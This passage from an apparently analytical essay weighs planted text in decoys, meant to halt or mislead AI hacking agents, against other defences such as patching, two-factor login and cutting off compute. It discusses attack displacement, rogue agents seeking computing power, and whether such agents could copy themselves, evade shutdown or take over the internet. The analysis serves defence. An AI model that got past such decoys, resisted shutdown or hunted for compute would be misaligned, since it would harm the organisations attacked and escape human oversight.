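If strong defenders become harder to attack, a criminal's agent may turn to weaker ones. Suppose an agent can attack ten networks a month. The possible targets are ten banks, where an attack yields $50,000 on average, and 90 clinics, where it yields $30,000. The agent attacks the banks and steals about $500,000. The banks then plant text that stops 65 per cent of attacks, which cuts their average to $17,500. The agent switches to ten of the clinics and steals about $300,000.

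The banks are $500,000 better off, but the public as a whole has gained only $200,000, and it could even lose. If an attack on a clinic does $60,000 of harm on average, counting cancelled appointments and leaked records, the total harm is $600,000, more than the banks were losing. Real attacks can do far more harm than the attacker gains. WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments, while Murphy and Stone put the damage at about $4 billion.

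In this example the agent can attack only ten networks, so it has to choose. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled people has limited attackers in the same way, and that many badly defended firms have escaped attack because they weren't worth a person's time. AI agents ease that shortage. With enough computing power, the agent could attack all 100 networks at once, since each is worth attacking. Protecting the banks would then send no extra attacks to the clinics, because the agent would already be attacking them.

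Pasquini and colleagues argue that planted text makes agents less predictable for their operators, which raises the cost of attacks and makes them harder to automate on a large scale. If operators have to put people back in charge of their agents, small firms may regain some of the protection they had when attacks took more human work. This would require planting text in many networks, because doing so in only a few well-protected agencies would hardly affect a criminal's costs.

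Displacement also depends on whether attackers can tell which networks have payloads. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an experiment in which 130 professional testers attacked a network. Those who had heard that it might contain decoys were slower and made less progress, even if they never came across one. Similarly, Tracebit found that AI agents were much less likely to reach the worst outcomes when their instructions warned of possible deception.

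Tracebit points out that defenders can't use this result directly, because they don't write the attacker's instructions. But if decoys became common, attackers might warn their agents about them, which would make the agents more cautious in every network, including those without decoys. The warning could also help agents recognise decoys, so the overall effect is uncertain. Any benefit to networks without decoys would probably come from cheap decoys in many places, since attackers have little reason to warn their agents about decoys that only the NSA has.

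A rogue agent might behave differently from a criminal's agent. If it needs computing power, almost any large group of machines will do, so an agent that fails to get into an agency's network could try a university's. If it needs something that only one organisation has, attacking another won't help. Another company's servers, for example, would not have held the clues that OpenAI's agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Text that protects an agency's unique secrets should therefore divert few attacks to other organisations, though it also does little for their security.

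Agencies also have a selfish reason to help weaker organisations. Ee and colleagues note that an intruder can use poorly maintained open-source software to reach much better defended targets. An agency that protects only its own network can still be attacked through its suppliers.

### What else the money could buy

For a weak defender, the choice is between planted text and several other ways to spend a little more money or time.

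| Measure | Effect on an attacking agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security fixes | Closes a way in, whatever model the agent uses | Testing and downtime |
| Two-factor login | Makes a stolen password much less useful | Doesn't stop attacks through software flaws |
| Decoys that raise alerts | Reveal the agent | Somebody has to respond |
| Planted text | May halt or mislead the agent | Depends on the model and goes out of date |
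| Cutting off computing power or money | Can end many attacks at once | Providers and governments have to do it |

Security fixes and two-factor login look like the better first purchase. They work against people as well as AI agents, and an attacker can't get around them by switching models. In Ghifiardi's experiment, closing the leak prevented as many thefts as a canary did. Limiting what each account can do also helps against unknown flaws, because an agent that steals a receptionist's login can reach only what the receptionist needs.

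AI is making software fixes much cheaper to write. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68 per cent, at an average cost of $152 per task. But a shortage of fixes doesn't hold weak defenders back. Google's Project Zero team, which hunts for flaws in widely used software, says that makers met its deadline for fixing 96.9 per cent of the flaws it reported. Extra money may do more good if it goes towards listing the machines a hospital owns, or testing whether a fix will break its equipment.

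Planted text costs so little that it competes with any of this mainly for staff time. If a firm's only IT worker has one free afternoon, turning on two-factor login is probably a better use of it than installing decoys. A firm that has already done the basics can reasonably add a canary with free text in it.

A cloud provider can cut off a rogue agent's computing power by closing its account. This protects every organisation the agent was attacking from that account, including those with no security staff, at no cost to them. It works less well if the agent runs on hacked machines or has spread across several countries whose authorities would have to cooperate. Ee and colleagues also warn that computing power may limit agents less as models become more efficient.

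Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that several security experts think established controls can largely contain the danger. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, says that Anthropic's most capable models need specialised machines found only in data centres, so they could not copy themselves and run elsewhere. If he is right, a rogue agent based on one of these models could be shut down. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware, so his argument doesn't cover most of the agents a clinic is likely to face.

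Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet. Martin objects that Amodei did not explain how the swarm would survive or escape law enforcement.

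These experts are mainly arguing against predictions of catastrophe, and Hartman's advice is for companies that build and run agents. A hospital can restrict the accounts that a stranger's agent might steal, but not the agent itself. The experts' case supports spending on ordinary controls before spending on planted text, but those controls help only where they are installed, and the British figures show that they often aren't.

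Murphy and Stone doubt that firms will catch up in time. Most increase their security spending only after an attack, and if attacks rise everywhere at once, there won't be enough specialists to hire. Firms also rarely pay for the harm that a breach does to their customers, so they spend less on security than the public would want. Ee and colleagues add that weak defenders have too little money to attract commercial developers, and conclude that governments and philanthropists will have to pay for tools that suit these defenders.

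Free payloads are consistent with this neglect, because Tracebit can copy the text at no cost and the research advertises its product. It would cost Tracebit more to send someone to a rural hospital to install the decoys, change the text when attackers switch models and answer the alerts. A subsidy would do more good paying for that person than for more text.
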